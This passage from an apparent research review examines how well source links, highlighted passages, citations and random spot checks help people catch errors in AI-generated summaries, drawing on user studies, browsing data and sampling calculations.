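| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
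| Correct answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The estimates in the last two rows follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

Share of wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the group with explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%, so they caught only about 40% of the errors. Irons and colleagues also tested error detection directly and found it significantly worse in this group than in the other two.

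People given the three passages were 28% faster than people given the full article, and the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance. They seem to have caught slightly more of the errors but rejected more of the correct answers. This is good evidence for the third premise, at least for simple material. But they still missed about a fifth of the errors, even though they had been told to look for them.

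Overall accuracy makes the explanations look much better than they were. Because 70% of the answers were correct, a person who accepted everything would have scored 70%. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, the group with explanations would have had the highest accuracy, at 92%, while still missing most of the errors. This group also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did, although it didn't trust the supporting information any more than they did.

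The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage, however. The prompt told the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong, but participants were told that another AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, and would probably have done so more often if asked for an honest check. Even then it could mislead people, as GPT-5 did in Verma's test of legal citations when it invented justifications for bad ones. The participants also had no article to compare the explanation with. The results are therefore a strong reason not to replace the source with an AI's argument, but they are weaker evidence on whether to show an explanation next to a link.

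Two other features of the experiment affect how far the results apply to a longer summary. The articles were short enough that people with the PDF needed less than four minutes for five answers. Finding the evidence in a 30-page report without links would take much longer, so passages would save more time. But some of the errors were crude, and it is easier to notice that a study took place in Scotland and not Alberta than that one of two pump alarms wasn't a failure.

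### Interfaces for checking

Four other studies tested interfaces that show the evidence next to the text. Traceable Text links phrases in a summary to a medical note, and SymGen links values to a table of data. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested an interface for AI answers about scientific papers. It splits a sentence into claims, lists excerpts for and against each claim, and opens the paper at the excerpt. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested an interface where clicking a summary sentence opens the patient's note at the most similar sentence.

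| Interface | People in the analysis | Measured time | Measured correctness | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable Text | 20 | 1.8 minutes per question with links, 2.9 without, when the summary had errors | 70% of answers right with links, 12.5% without, when the summary had errors | No significant difference in confidence or difficulty |
| SymGen | 60 recruited | 1.98 minutes per summary with links, 2.50 without | No difference in finding errors | More confident, and found it easier |
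| Attribution Gradients | 20 | 103 seconds to reach the first source, 152 with other tools | Too few corrections to compare | No difference in difficulty, but more willing to use it again |
| Click-to-inspect | 46 | Not measured | Not measured | Usability score of 86 out of 100 |

The gain with Traceable Text is by far the largest. Each person answered four questions about summaries that contained real GPT-4 errors, two with links and two without, so the percentages represent 28 right answers out of 40 with links and 5 out of 40 without. Participants had to pick all the correct options out of five, which required noticing that the summary and the note disagreed. Without links, they still had the note but seem to have relied mostly on the summary. They were about as confident as they were with links, so they probably didn't realise that the summary had misled them.

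The team made the questions tricky on purpose, so the gain would probably be smaller in everyday reading. On summaries that experts had verified, people answered 90% of the questions correctly with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the SymGen study, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked people whether summaries of basketball games matched the statistics. The researchers had put an error in about half of the summaries by replacing one field with another whose value differed by at most two. The links showed that the number came from the wrong field, but people found the errors equally often with and without links. People took about a fifth less time with the links, and 83% agreed that the links made the task easier. On the exit survey, 72% also agreed that the links made them more confident, although their answers were no more accurate.

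The two studies' results may differ because of what participants would have done without links. In the SymGen study, participants knew they were looking for errors and received a bonus for each right answer, so those without links had a reason to check the table until they were sure. In the Traceable Text study, participants were answering questions about a patient's care and could easily trust the summary without checking it. Links may improve accuracy mostly for people who would otherwise not look at the source, and save time for those who would.

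People using the Attribution Gradients interface spent the time they saved on more reading. The participants, mostly graduate students, had to correct and expand a paragraph of an AI answer, once with this interface and once with two commercial tools that also link to passages, ChatDOC and Elicit. With Attribution Gradients, they opened 4.5 papers on average, compared with 1.3 with the commercial tools, and the median visit to a paper lasted 103 seconds, compared with 57. In total, they had the papers open for about six times as long.

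An outside expert graded the revised paragraphs without knowing which tool people had used. Paragraphs revised with the new interface averaged 3.65 out of 5, and those revised with the other tools averaged 2.35. The better grades came largely from added detail, which is different from finding errors. The researchers hadn't planted any errors, and participants made only a handful of corrections. All the corrections came from people using the new interface, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Five people added false information, all while using the other tools.

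These results are encouraging given that the evidence in the interface was quite poor. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 40 excerpts and found only 52.5% relevant to the claim. Seven participants noticed that the system had put evidence in the wrong category, and nobody using the interface added a false fact. People can apparently cope with many bad links if the bad ones are easy to spot.

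In the click-to-inspect study, 46 participants, from medical students to senior doctors, tried the interface on invented patient records and rated it. They liked it, and one said that it "saves a lot of time". But Parambath and colleagues didn't measure the time or accuracy of checking, and they acknowledge that the study can't show whether the interface helps clinicians find errors. All three researchers own shares in Abstractive Health, the company that developed the interface.

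Ratings like these are a poor substitute for measuring errors. SymGen's links raised confidence without improving detection, and the CSIRO participants who missed most of the errors were as confident as everyone else. The click-to-inspect software also has a weakness that a usability score wouldn't reveal. It labels a summary sentence "verified" if its similarity to a sentence in the note is at least 0.70, where 1 means identical in meaning. A sentence can be similar to one in the note without being supported by it, so the false claim about the pump might well pass.

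### When a narrow passage misleads

Short passages work less well for long answers. Irons and colleagues also analysed the short facts (locations and technologies) separately from the lists and summaries (threats, main findings and recommended actions). The three groups were about equally accurate on the short facts. On the longer answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an AI explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the three passages, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08).

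People with passages also accepted fewer of the long answers than people with the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that they may have rejected answers they couldn't fully confirm. For example, the correct answer about threats to the capercaillie included predators, changes in spring weather and the loss of eggs and chicks. If the three paragraphs mentioned only the predators, a careful reader couldn't tell whether the weather was an error or was mentioned elsewhere in the article. The researchers had no firm prediction for this analysis and call it exploratory, but the explanation is plausible. Similarly, Slobodkin and colleagues' annotators rejected sentences whose missing support was often right next to the highlighted span.

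Rejecting a correct claim is usually safer than accepting a false one, but it makes checking take longer. If all twenty claims in the pump summary were correct and the manager rejected 16% of them, about three would need a second look. The manager would then have to search the report for those claims, which is the work the links were supposed to save.

A reader who sees only excerpts can also miss information. In *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2023), people validated details that software had extracted from documents. This approach was about as precise as manual work and took a fraction of the time. But according to Irons and colleagues, who cite the study, people were more likely to miss key information than when they searched the full text.

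A span that makes a false claim look true is more dangerous. For example, a link might highlight the words about the seal lasting until June but leave out the condition about the load. None of these experiments tested how often people are misled by such spans. The wrong answers in the CSIRO study came from a model that invented false details, and the errors in the SymGen study were wrong numbers.

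An interface can reduce both problems by highlighting the span inside the full document, as Traceable Text, Attribution Gradients and the click-to-inspect interface do. The reader gets to the right place quickly and can keep reading if the span isn't enough. They still have to notice when it isn't, which may be hard in the click-to-inspect interface because it highlights only one sentence of the note, even when the summary combines several.

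In the Attribution Gradients study, participants made all their corrections while looking at the paper itself. One AI answer described a method for testing whether "the response" to a question covered its different aspects. After reading the excerpts in context, three participants changed "the response" to "RAG systems" (AI systems that search for documents before answering), because the method was meant to assess how well such systems perform across many questions.

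## How citations affect trust when few people open them

The fourth premise is that reviewers compare claims with passages instead of treating the link itself as proof. The experiments on checking can't test this because their participants had agreed to check.

A link can work as *evidence*, when the reader opens it and compares the passage with the claim, or as a *cue*, when its mere presence makes the claim look well founded. For example, the link behind "the pump failed twice in March" leads to a passage that confirms only one failure. The plant manager will stop believing the claim if they open the link, but may believe it a little more than before if they only notice that the link is there.

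Trusting a citation without opening it can be reasonable. In a scholarly article, a footnote takes the writer some effort and makes mistakes easier to expose, so it justifies some confidence. But the presence of a citation is informative only if citations appear more often on true claims than on false ones. If a system attaches a link to every sentence, the presence of a link doesn't help readers tell which sentences are true. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about sources, and one described the impression citations give: "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

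### How often people open links

People who see an AI summary in Google rarely open its links. The best data come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which covers 900 American adults who let an app track their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different searches, and 12,593 of these produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. At that rate, someone who sees five summaries a day would open a link about once every three weeks.

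The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers had to infer the clicks. They ran the same searches again in April, collected up to three links from each summary, and checked whether the next page a person had visited was among them. They would have missed clicks on any other links. If the summaries had eight links, as Google's typically did in the 2026 audit of trending searches, and people clicked all eight equally often, the rate would be nearer 3%. But the researchers also counted a visit to a page as a click on the summary if the page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, which could have inflated the rate.

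Google rejected the findings, saying the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and didn't represent its traffic, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The objection is partly valid for the study's best-known comparison, that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one. Summaries appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two, and somebody who types the name of a website probably wants to go there anyway. The 1% figure doesn't depend on this comparison. A different mix of searches might double or triple it, but most readers would still not open links.

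Most of these people weren't reviewing anything, however. Someone who wants to know when a museum opens has little reason to verify the answer. The students in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) are closer to the reviewers in the fourth premise. Without mentioning the references, the researchers asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI assistants and judge their accuracy. Even so, the students' highest rates of using references, for ChatGPT, were only about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for assistants with poor references.

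This was a small study of assistants from July 2025, and its main text doesn't define the rates precisely. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the students clicked 12% of the references, they opened about one per answer, which would be a reasonable spot check. If they clicked a reference in 12% of the answers, they checked only about one answer in eight. Students might also have been able to judge answers to some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, without help.

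People can also question an answer without opening a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of conversations. The records don't include clicks, so the study relied on the messages, which a language model classified. In 28.7% of the 368,644 pairs where the user was replying to something that could be checked, the user asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer.

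That rate is much higher than 1%, but it measures something else. It excludes everyone who read the answer and wrote nothing more, and a user who asks "are you sure?" is only asking the system that made the claim. The questioning was also unevenly spread. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers.

Biswas and Lin found that users questioned answers more often when they contained a web address. Compared with moving on, users were 1.7 times as likely to ask for support after such an answer and 1.9 times as likely to dispute it. If links mainly made people less critical, we would expect the opposite. But the result may arise because doubtful users ask for sources and then stay doubtful. The comparison controlled for the topic, the length of the answer and its position in the conversation, but not for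 whether the user had already questioned an earlier answer.

An answer can also sound well sourced without having a link. About 32% of the answers used phrases that appealed to research, experts or reports, while only 1.3% contained a web address. Both figures are rough, because the program that looked for such phrases was right only about two thirds of the time and the collections don't preserve every link that users saw. Even so, answers with such phrases often give the reader no source to open.

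People's reports of their own habits sound more reassuring. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verify its answers, and 14 said they always do. The other 947 said they verify some of the time, most commonly by searching online or reviewing the sources the AI provides. This is compatible with the browsing data, since a person who opens one link in a hundred does verify some of the time. Respondents were also aware of the risk, as 81% said they had received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, even if only rarely.

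In everyday searches, then, people mostly don't compare summaries with their sources, so the first half of the fourth premise is false there. The evidence on people with a reason to check is thinner and suggests they compare occasionally.

### Links as cues

If few people open links, it matters how links affect the readers who don't. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust with 303 people recruited online. Each person typed in ten of their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4, were cut to at most three sentences, and had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants saw addresses from the top Google results for the answer, while others saw random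 addresses from other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so one citation seems to have raised trust about as much as five did.

The study by Ding and colleagues is only weak evidence that random citations raise trust, though it reports that they do and is often cited for this. Adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, trust was 0.39 points higher with valid citations than with none. It was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, which leaves a gain of 0.13 over no citations. With standard errors of about 0.09, the true gain could well be zero.

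The 0.27-point difference is puzzling because a random citation looks the same as a valid one until someone hovers over it, and participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, about 10%. To lower the average by 0.27 points, the answers they checked would have to score nearly three points lower. In fact, checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about half a point below the average for all answers with citations. Much of the difference probably came from who was in each group. Each person gave ten ratings, but the analysis treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, which makes it easier to mistake chance differences between people for effects of the citations. The gain of about 0.4 points from having citations is larger and more believable, but the same problem makes it less certain than the paper suggests.

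People who hovered over a random citation saw an address that had nothing to do with their question, yet they trusted the chatbot's next answers about as much as before. This is a discouraging sign for spot-checking, which is only useful if a bad link changes how the reader treats the rest of the text. However, the number of cases was small, and an odd-looking address is less striking than a page that contradicts the claim.

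A larger sample comes from Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and vote for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from spring 2025 and estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.21 for the number of citations and 0.33 for the length of the answer, where zero means no association.

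For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). One would expect this if voters saw the links but didn't open them.

Answer length is another possible explanation, since longer answers tend to have more claims and more citations of both kinds, and people like longer answers. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Voters also said which answer they preferred, not which they trusted. They did seem to notice where the links went. With the number of citations held constant, answers that linked to technical sites, community blogs and social media tended to get more votes, and answers that linked to Wikipedia tended to get fewer. Readers can often see a site's name without opening the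 page, so even this pattern may be a response to the name alone.

An experiment by Warren and colleagues isolates the cue better than either of these studies, because the 5,151 participants saw only a screenshot and couldn't open any sources. The screenshot showed a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine, either correctly or incorrectly. Some participants saw source icons below the answer, some saw various statements of the AI's confidence, and some saw neither. After rating the answer, they learned whether it was correct and rated the chatbot again.

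People trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than answers with no indicator. The increase in trust that Ding and colleagues found was also small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. Together, the experiments suggest that a citation increases people's trust in an answer only slightly, if at all.

Even a small effect could matter when people have little else to judge an answer by. In the same experiment, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and that of wrong answers at 3.63, even though one wrong answer said to water a snake plant every day. Once participants knew which answers were correct, the indicators no longer affected their trust. But ordinary users seldom find out right away whether an answer was correct, so they may act on their first impression.

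### When people do read the sources

Sources can also make people less likely to accept wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with and without explanations and clickable sources. The study measured *reliance*, or whether people go along with an answer, and not just how much they say they trust it. Explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Clickable sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones.

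According to Warren and colleagues' summary of that study, people who verified the sources got better at telling when to rely on the AI, although some over-reliance remained. The sources also made people more confident in their own answers. So people who opened the links may have used them as evidence, while others may have treated their presence as a cue to trust the AI.

In a recent study of doctors, reading the sources was compulsory. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an AI system called CORA that answers multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. It searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, chooses an answer and cites the passages it used. The 46 participants were physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, and each answered 16 questions in three steps:

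1. The physician answered the question alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with relevant sentences highlighted, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

The physicians couldn't skip the ratings, and the invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong. The instructions told them to judge the support for an answer separately from whether they thought it was correct.

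The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. In total, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Both CORA and the physicians were right more often when the physicians found supporting passages. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of them found at least one supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others. The physicians' own final answers were right 87.7% of the time when they saw support and 65.5% when they didn't. In the audit of health questions in Google's AI Overviews, by contrast, well-supported answers were no better medically. One likely reason for the difference is that CORA searched only guidelines and a textbook, while Google links to the open web.

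But apparent support also made physicians more likely to give up a correct answer. The table shows what they did when only they or only CORA had the right answer.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician changed to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

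The physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when no passage seemed to support it, but when one did, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues conclude that a citation on the right topic that doesn't establish the claim may be more dangerous than no citation at all. For example, the cited passage might concern the right disease and drug but lack the fact that decides the question. The pump link is also on the right topic but doesn't establish the claim.

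It was reasonable for the physicians to defer to CORA. In the 144 disagreements where a passage seemed to support it, CORA was right 121 times (84%), so a physician who couldn't tell when it was wrong would do well to switch every time. Physicians lost more correct answers by ignoring CORA when it was right (61) than by following it when it was wrong (17). The counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of all 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher than their actual 82.6% if they had accepted every answer without reading anything.

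Reading the sources can still help, because average accuracy hides how often people catch errors, as it did in the CSIRO experiment. Here, physicians resisted wrong advice nearly every time when the passages looked unsupportive, but about a third of the time when they looked supportive. Spot checks likewise catch claims whose passages visibly fail to support them but miss those whose passages only look supportive.

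Several limits make the danger hard to measure:

- *The researchers didn't vary the support.* It was the physicians' own judgement, made after they had seen CORA's answer. A physician who was unsure, or whom CORA's answer had already persuaded, may have been readier both to see support and to switch. The passages need not have caused the switch.
- *The cells are small.* Only 48 decisions involved a right physician and a wrong CORA. The 95% confidence intervals for keeping the right answer are 17–53% with apparent support and 79–100% without it. They don't overlap, so there is probably a real difference, but it could be much smaller than 57 percentage points.
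- *No group saw CORA's answers without citations.* The study therefore can't show whether citations made physicians better or worse at resisting wrong advice overall. Nor can it separate the effect of CORA from that of thinking again. The counts imply that six physicians' answers changed from right to wrong even though CORA had agreed with them.
- *The questions favoured CORA.* The researchers used only questions for which its search had found enough material, which was fewer than half of the original set.

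Chanda and colleagues also assume that no passage could truly support a wrong answer, but a guideline can be out of date and a textbook can be mistaken. In some of the 23 cases, the physician may have compared the passage and the answer correctly and still been misled. In the others, the physician misjudged the passage. The physicians had read the passage in both kinds of case, so getting more people to open links would satisfy the fourth premise without preventing these errors.

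### Less trust, but no more editing

An interface can make people more sceptical without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that split an AI answer about scientific papers into claims and matched them with claims and evidence from the papers. It marked claims in the answer that had no match and relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. The comparison interface, which was more like a commercial product, highlighted sentences in the answer and opened the source text behind a sentence when users clicked it.

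Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA used each interface to improve an AI-written draft of about 300 words on four papers about Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against criticism. The guideline was 20 minutes per draft.

| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
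| Confidence in their own edits and final text (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant. People trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with ordinary links but kept about as much of its draft. People who trusted the AI more also edited less when they had ordinary links (a correlation of 0.57), but trust and editing were almost unrelated with PaperTrail (0.06).

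Reliance here means how little people edited:

Reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

The calculation ignores common words such as "the" and differences in word endings. If the draft has 200 remaining words and a participant replaces 50 of them, reliance is 0.75. This is a crude measure of over-reliance. Someone who checks every claim, finds them all correct and changes nothing gets the same maximum score of 1 as someone who checks nothing. One participant reported making no edits but asking the chatbot questions to verify the text. The measure also gives no extra weight to correcting an important error. The trust questions were about the AI that answered participants' questions, not the draft they were editing.

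The study therefore doesn't show that people knowingly left errors in the text. With 26 participants, it could also have missed a modest change in editing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished. Some had rushed through without using the interface, which may be common outside an experiment, and others found the system too slow to engage with.

The participants' comments suggest that lack of time was the main obstacle to checking. More than half mentioned time, and several complained that the system responded slowly. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Someone who trusts the AI less has a reason to check its claims but may still not have time to do it. Another participant hadn't read the papers and didn't believe everything the AI said, but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand".

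## What a few checked claims say about the rest

The fifth premise is that readers can learn about unchecked claims by checking others. If they pick claims at random, they can calculate how much they learn about the rest. If they pick claims some other way, how much they learn depends on how the system produced the claims and links, and whether it produced the unchecked ones in the same way.

### The chance of finding an error

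Suppose a summary has *n* claims, *f* of them unsupported, and the reader checks *b* different claims at random. The first check misses the unsupported claims with probability (*n* − *f*) ÷ *n*. If it does, one fewer supported claim remains, so the second check misses with probability (*n* − *f* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1), and so on. The chance that all *b* checks miss is the product of these fractions.

With 40 claims, four of them unsupported, and five checks, this is

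36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 = 0.573

The five checks therefore find at least one error 43% of the time. Ten checks find at least one 70% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 21 checks, more than half the claims in the summary.

| Unsupported claims out of 40 | Chance that 5 checks find one | Chance that 10 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 38 |
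| 2 | 24% | 44% | 31 |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 21 |
| 8 | 69% | 92% | 12 |

These figures assume that every check gives the right verdict. In the CSIRO experiment, people given three passages caught about 81% of the wrong answers and rejected about 16% of the correct ones. At those rates, ten checks would expose one of the four errors 61% of the time instead of 70%. False alarms would be a bigger problem, because ten checks of a flawless summary would produce at least one 83% of the time. A reader who finds a claim that seems wrong should therefore look at the surrounding text before giving up on the summary.

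### What a clean sample shows

If a share *p* of the claims in a long text is unsupported, *b* random checks will find no unsupported claims with probability (1 − *p*)^*b*. For ten checks, this probability is 5% when *p* is about 26%, so after ten checks that find no unsupported claims, a reader can be 95% confident that at most about 26% of the claims are unsupported. Thirty such checks lower the limit to about 10%, and 59 lower it to 5%.

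The limit is even less reassuring for the manager who checked five of the twenty claims about the inspection report and found all five supported. Under that limit, as many as eight of the other fifteen could be unsupported.

That is a worst case, and a reader who knows something about the system can do better. Bańka and Chudziak calculate the *predictive value of pass*, the probability that a text is free of errors given that it passed the check:

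Predictive value of pass = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

Here *p* is the probability, before any checking, that the text has no errors, and *q* is the probability that a text with errors passes the check. Suppose a 40-claim summary is equally likely to have no errors or four. If five claims are checked and all are correct, the probability that the summary has no errors rises from 50% to 64%. With ten correct claims it rises to 77%, and with 21 to 96%.

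The same number of checks is less informative in a longer text if the number of errors stays the same. Bańka and Chudziak find that a text with two errors passes five checks 22% of the time if it has 10 claims and 88% of the time if it has 80. The probability that a text that passes is error-free falls from 82% to 53%, hardly better than the 50% assumed before checking. Raising it to 90% would take 7 checks for the short text and 53 for the long one. Their simulation with claims from fact-checking datasets showed the same pattern, but it drew claims at random and used the known labels as verdicts, so its results could hardly have differed from the calculated ones.

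Length matters much less if the number of errors grows in proportion to it. When a fifth of the claims are unsupported, the predictive value falls only from 82% to 76% over the same range. A reader can therefore use a few checks to learn whether the error rate is very high, even in a long text, but not whether the text is free of errors. In the audit of health questions in Google's AI Overviews, about 43% of linked statements lacked support, and five random checks at that rate would find an unsupported statement 94% of the time. In the audit of trending searches, the rate was 11%, and five checks would find an unsupported statement only 44% of the time.

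### When errors cluster

People often check a whole paragraph, since they already have the right page open, but their chance of finding an error then depends on where the errors are. Suppose the 40 claims come in eight paragraphs of five. If the four errors are in four different paragraphs, checking one random paragraph finds an error 50% of the time. If the system misread one page and all four errors are in the same paragraph, the chance is 12.5%. Checking five claims picked at random would find an error 43% of the time in both cases, because the location of the errors doesn't affect a random sample of claims.

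Once a reader has found an error, clustering is useful, because the claims next to it are the best ones to check next.

Errors also seem to cluster in particular summaries. The overviews in the audit of trending searches had about 13 claims on average. If each had exactly 13 and errors fell independently, about 22% would have been fully supported, but 42% were. Variation in length explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. If some summaries are mostly sound and others have many errors, a few checks that find no errors are better evidence about the summary being checked than the worst case suggests. They are weaker evidence about the next summary from the same system.

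### Checking what matters or what looks odd

Random checks treat a wrong date and a wrong dose as equally important. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding which extracted values a person should review. In slightly rearranged form, review pays when

(1 − *q* − *r*) × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the probability that the value is already right, *r* is the probability that it is wrong after review, *L* is the loss from an error and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose 10% of the claims in a summary are wrong, checking leaves 2% wrong, and each check takes two dollars' worth of the manager's time. A check then pays if an error would cost more than 25 dollars. A claim about who wrote the report may not qualify, but the pump claim does if the manager might order a new pump because of it.

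If the five most important claims all hold, the manager has learned little about the other 35. That may not matter, since errors in the other claims would do less harm. A manager who also wants to estimate the overall error rate can select claims at random, giving important ones a higher but known chance of selection. The estimate then has to correct for this, so that a claim with twice the chance counts half as much. Zrnic and Candès (2024) use a similar idea in *Active Statistical Inference*. They collect a limited number of human labels, mostly where a model is unsure, and still get valid confidence intervals. According to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), the estimates can become very noisy if the model's uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors.

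Checking only surprising claims has the same weakness. Suppose eight of the 40 claims surprise the manager, who checks five of the eight. If two of the four errors are among those eight, the manager finds at least one 89% of the time. If none are, the manager finds no errors, however many surprising claims they check. The pump claim wouldn't surprise anyone who already thought the pump was unreliable.

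Many errors look ordinary. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) classifies 59 errors that experts confirmed in AI answers. Of these, 42% were wrong numeric thresholds, 24% were mistakes in the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only 10% were fabricated attributions. A cardiologist might notice a wrong threshold, but other readers would have no reason to be surprised by it.

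### Letting an automatic checker choose

An automatic checker can compare every claim with its source and send only the suspicious ones to a person. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this to medical summaries. GPT-5-mini scores each sentence five times for how well the source supports it, and the system flags sentences with a low average. To decide how low, the researchers used documents in which GPT-5 had already labelled the unsupported sentences. They chose the cut-off with the fewest flags that satisfied

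*n* ÷ (*n* + 1) × *R* + 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.15

where *n* is the number of labelled documents and *R* is the share of them in which at least one unsupported sentence has no flag. The second term allows for the possibility that the next document is a bad one. On average, the chance that a new document of the same kind contains an unflagged error is then at most 15%.

| Type of summary | Sentences flagged | Unsupported sentences caught | Summaries with an unflagged error |
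|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 13.7% | 87.5% | 12.2% |
| Hospital stays | 13.5% | 85.7% | 12.5% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 24.4% | 82.9% | 5.7% |
| Discharge summaries | 22.6% | 94.9% | 12.8% |
| Biomedical articles | 7.7% | 86.2% | 6.8% |

A person who checked the same number of sentences at random would catch a share of the errors equal only to the share of sentences checked. For the conversations, that would be 13.7% of the errors instead of 87.5%.

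The guarantee depends on how accurate the labels are, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may overlook the same errors. On a small set of documents labelled by clinicians, the system flagged 88% of the sentences the clinicians had marked as unsupported. But when Bedi and colleagues altered the labels so that they shared the checker's mistakes, the share of discharge summaries with an unflagged error rose to 27%. Flags also help only if they lead to corrections. In a preliminary study, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews and edited flagged and unflagged unsupported sentences at similar rates.

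Directed checks do worse when errors are rare and hard to recognise. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for comments in peer reviews that misstate the paper under review. A language model rewrites each comment as explicit premises, another model checks each premise against the paper, and the comment gets the score of its weakest premise. In reviews of language-processing papers, 4.8% of the comments contained a factual error. Among the 5% that looked most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random selection.

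Song and colleagues then simulated a person with time to check three comments per paper. Reading the three rated most suspicious would expose an error in 40% of the papers that had one and miss the errors in the other 60%. When GPT-5.5 scored the comments by judging them directly, the person would find an error in 29% of those papers.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked another AI's drafts using a limited number of lookups. It caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A single random lookup would have found the error 15% of the time, so the model's first choice was about twice as good as chance. Three different random lookups would have found it about 45% of the time, so choosing what to check made little difference with three lookups. These percentages are rough because there were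 only 25 drafts for each number of lookups.

Other signals can be better than a model's own confidence for deciding what a person should check. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares ways of choosing which answers to financial questions a person should review. For two models that tended to be overconfident, a detector that read the model's internal states caught more errors than the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true. When a person had time to review 20% of the answers, the gain was 7.5 percentage points for one model and 12 for the other.

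A person who reviews only the claims that an automated checker rejects won't see the errors it misses. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Human annotators couldn't trace the numbers in 53 claims to the stated source, and a language model used as a checker accepted 19 of those claims (36%). Of the 52 claims that both the model and a stricter, rule-based program accepted, 51 were traceable, but the program on its own accepted only about half of the traceable claims.

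False alarms use up the reader's time too. In the cardiology study, 235 of the 606 flags were mistakes by the checker, and only 284 were true hallucinations. Most of the others came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

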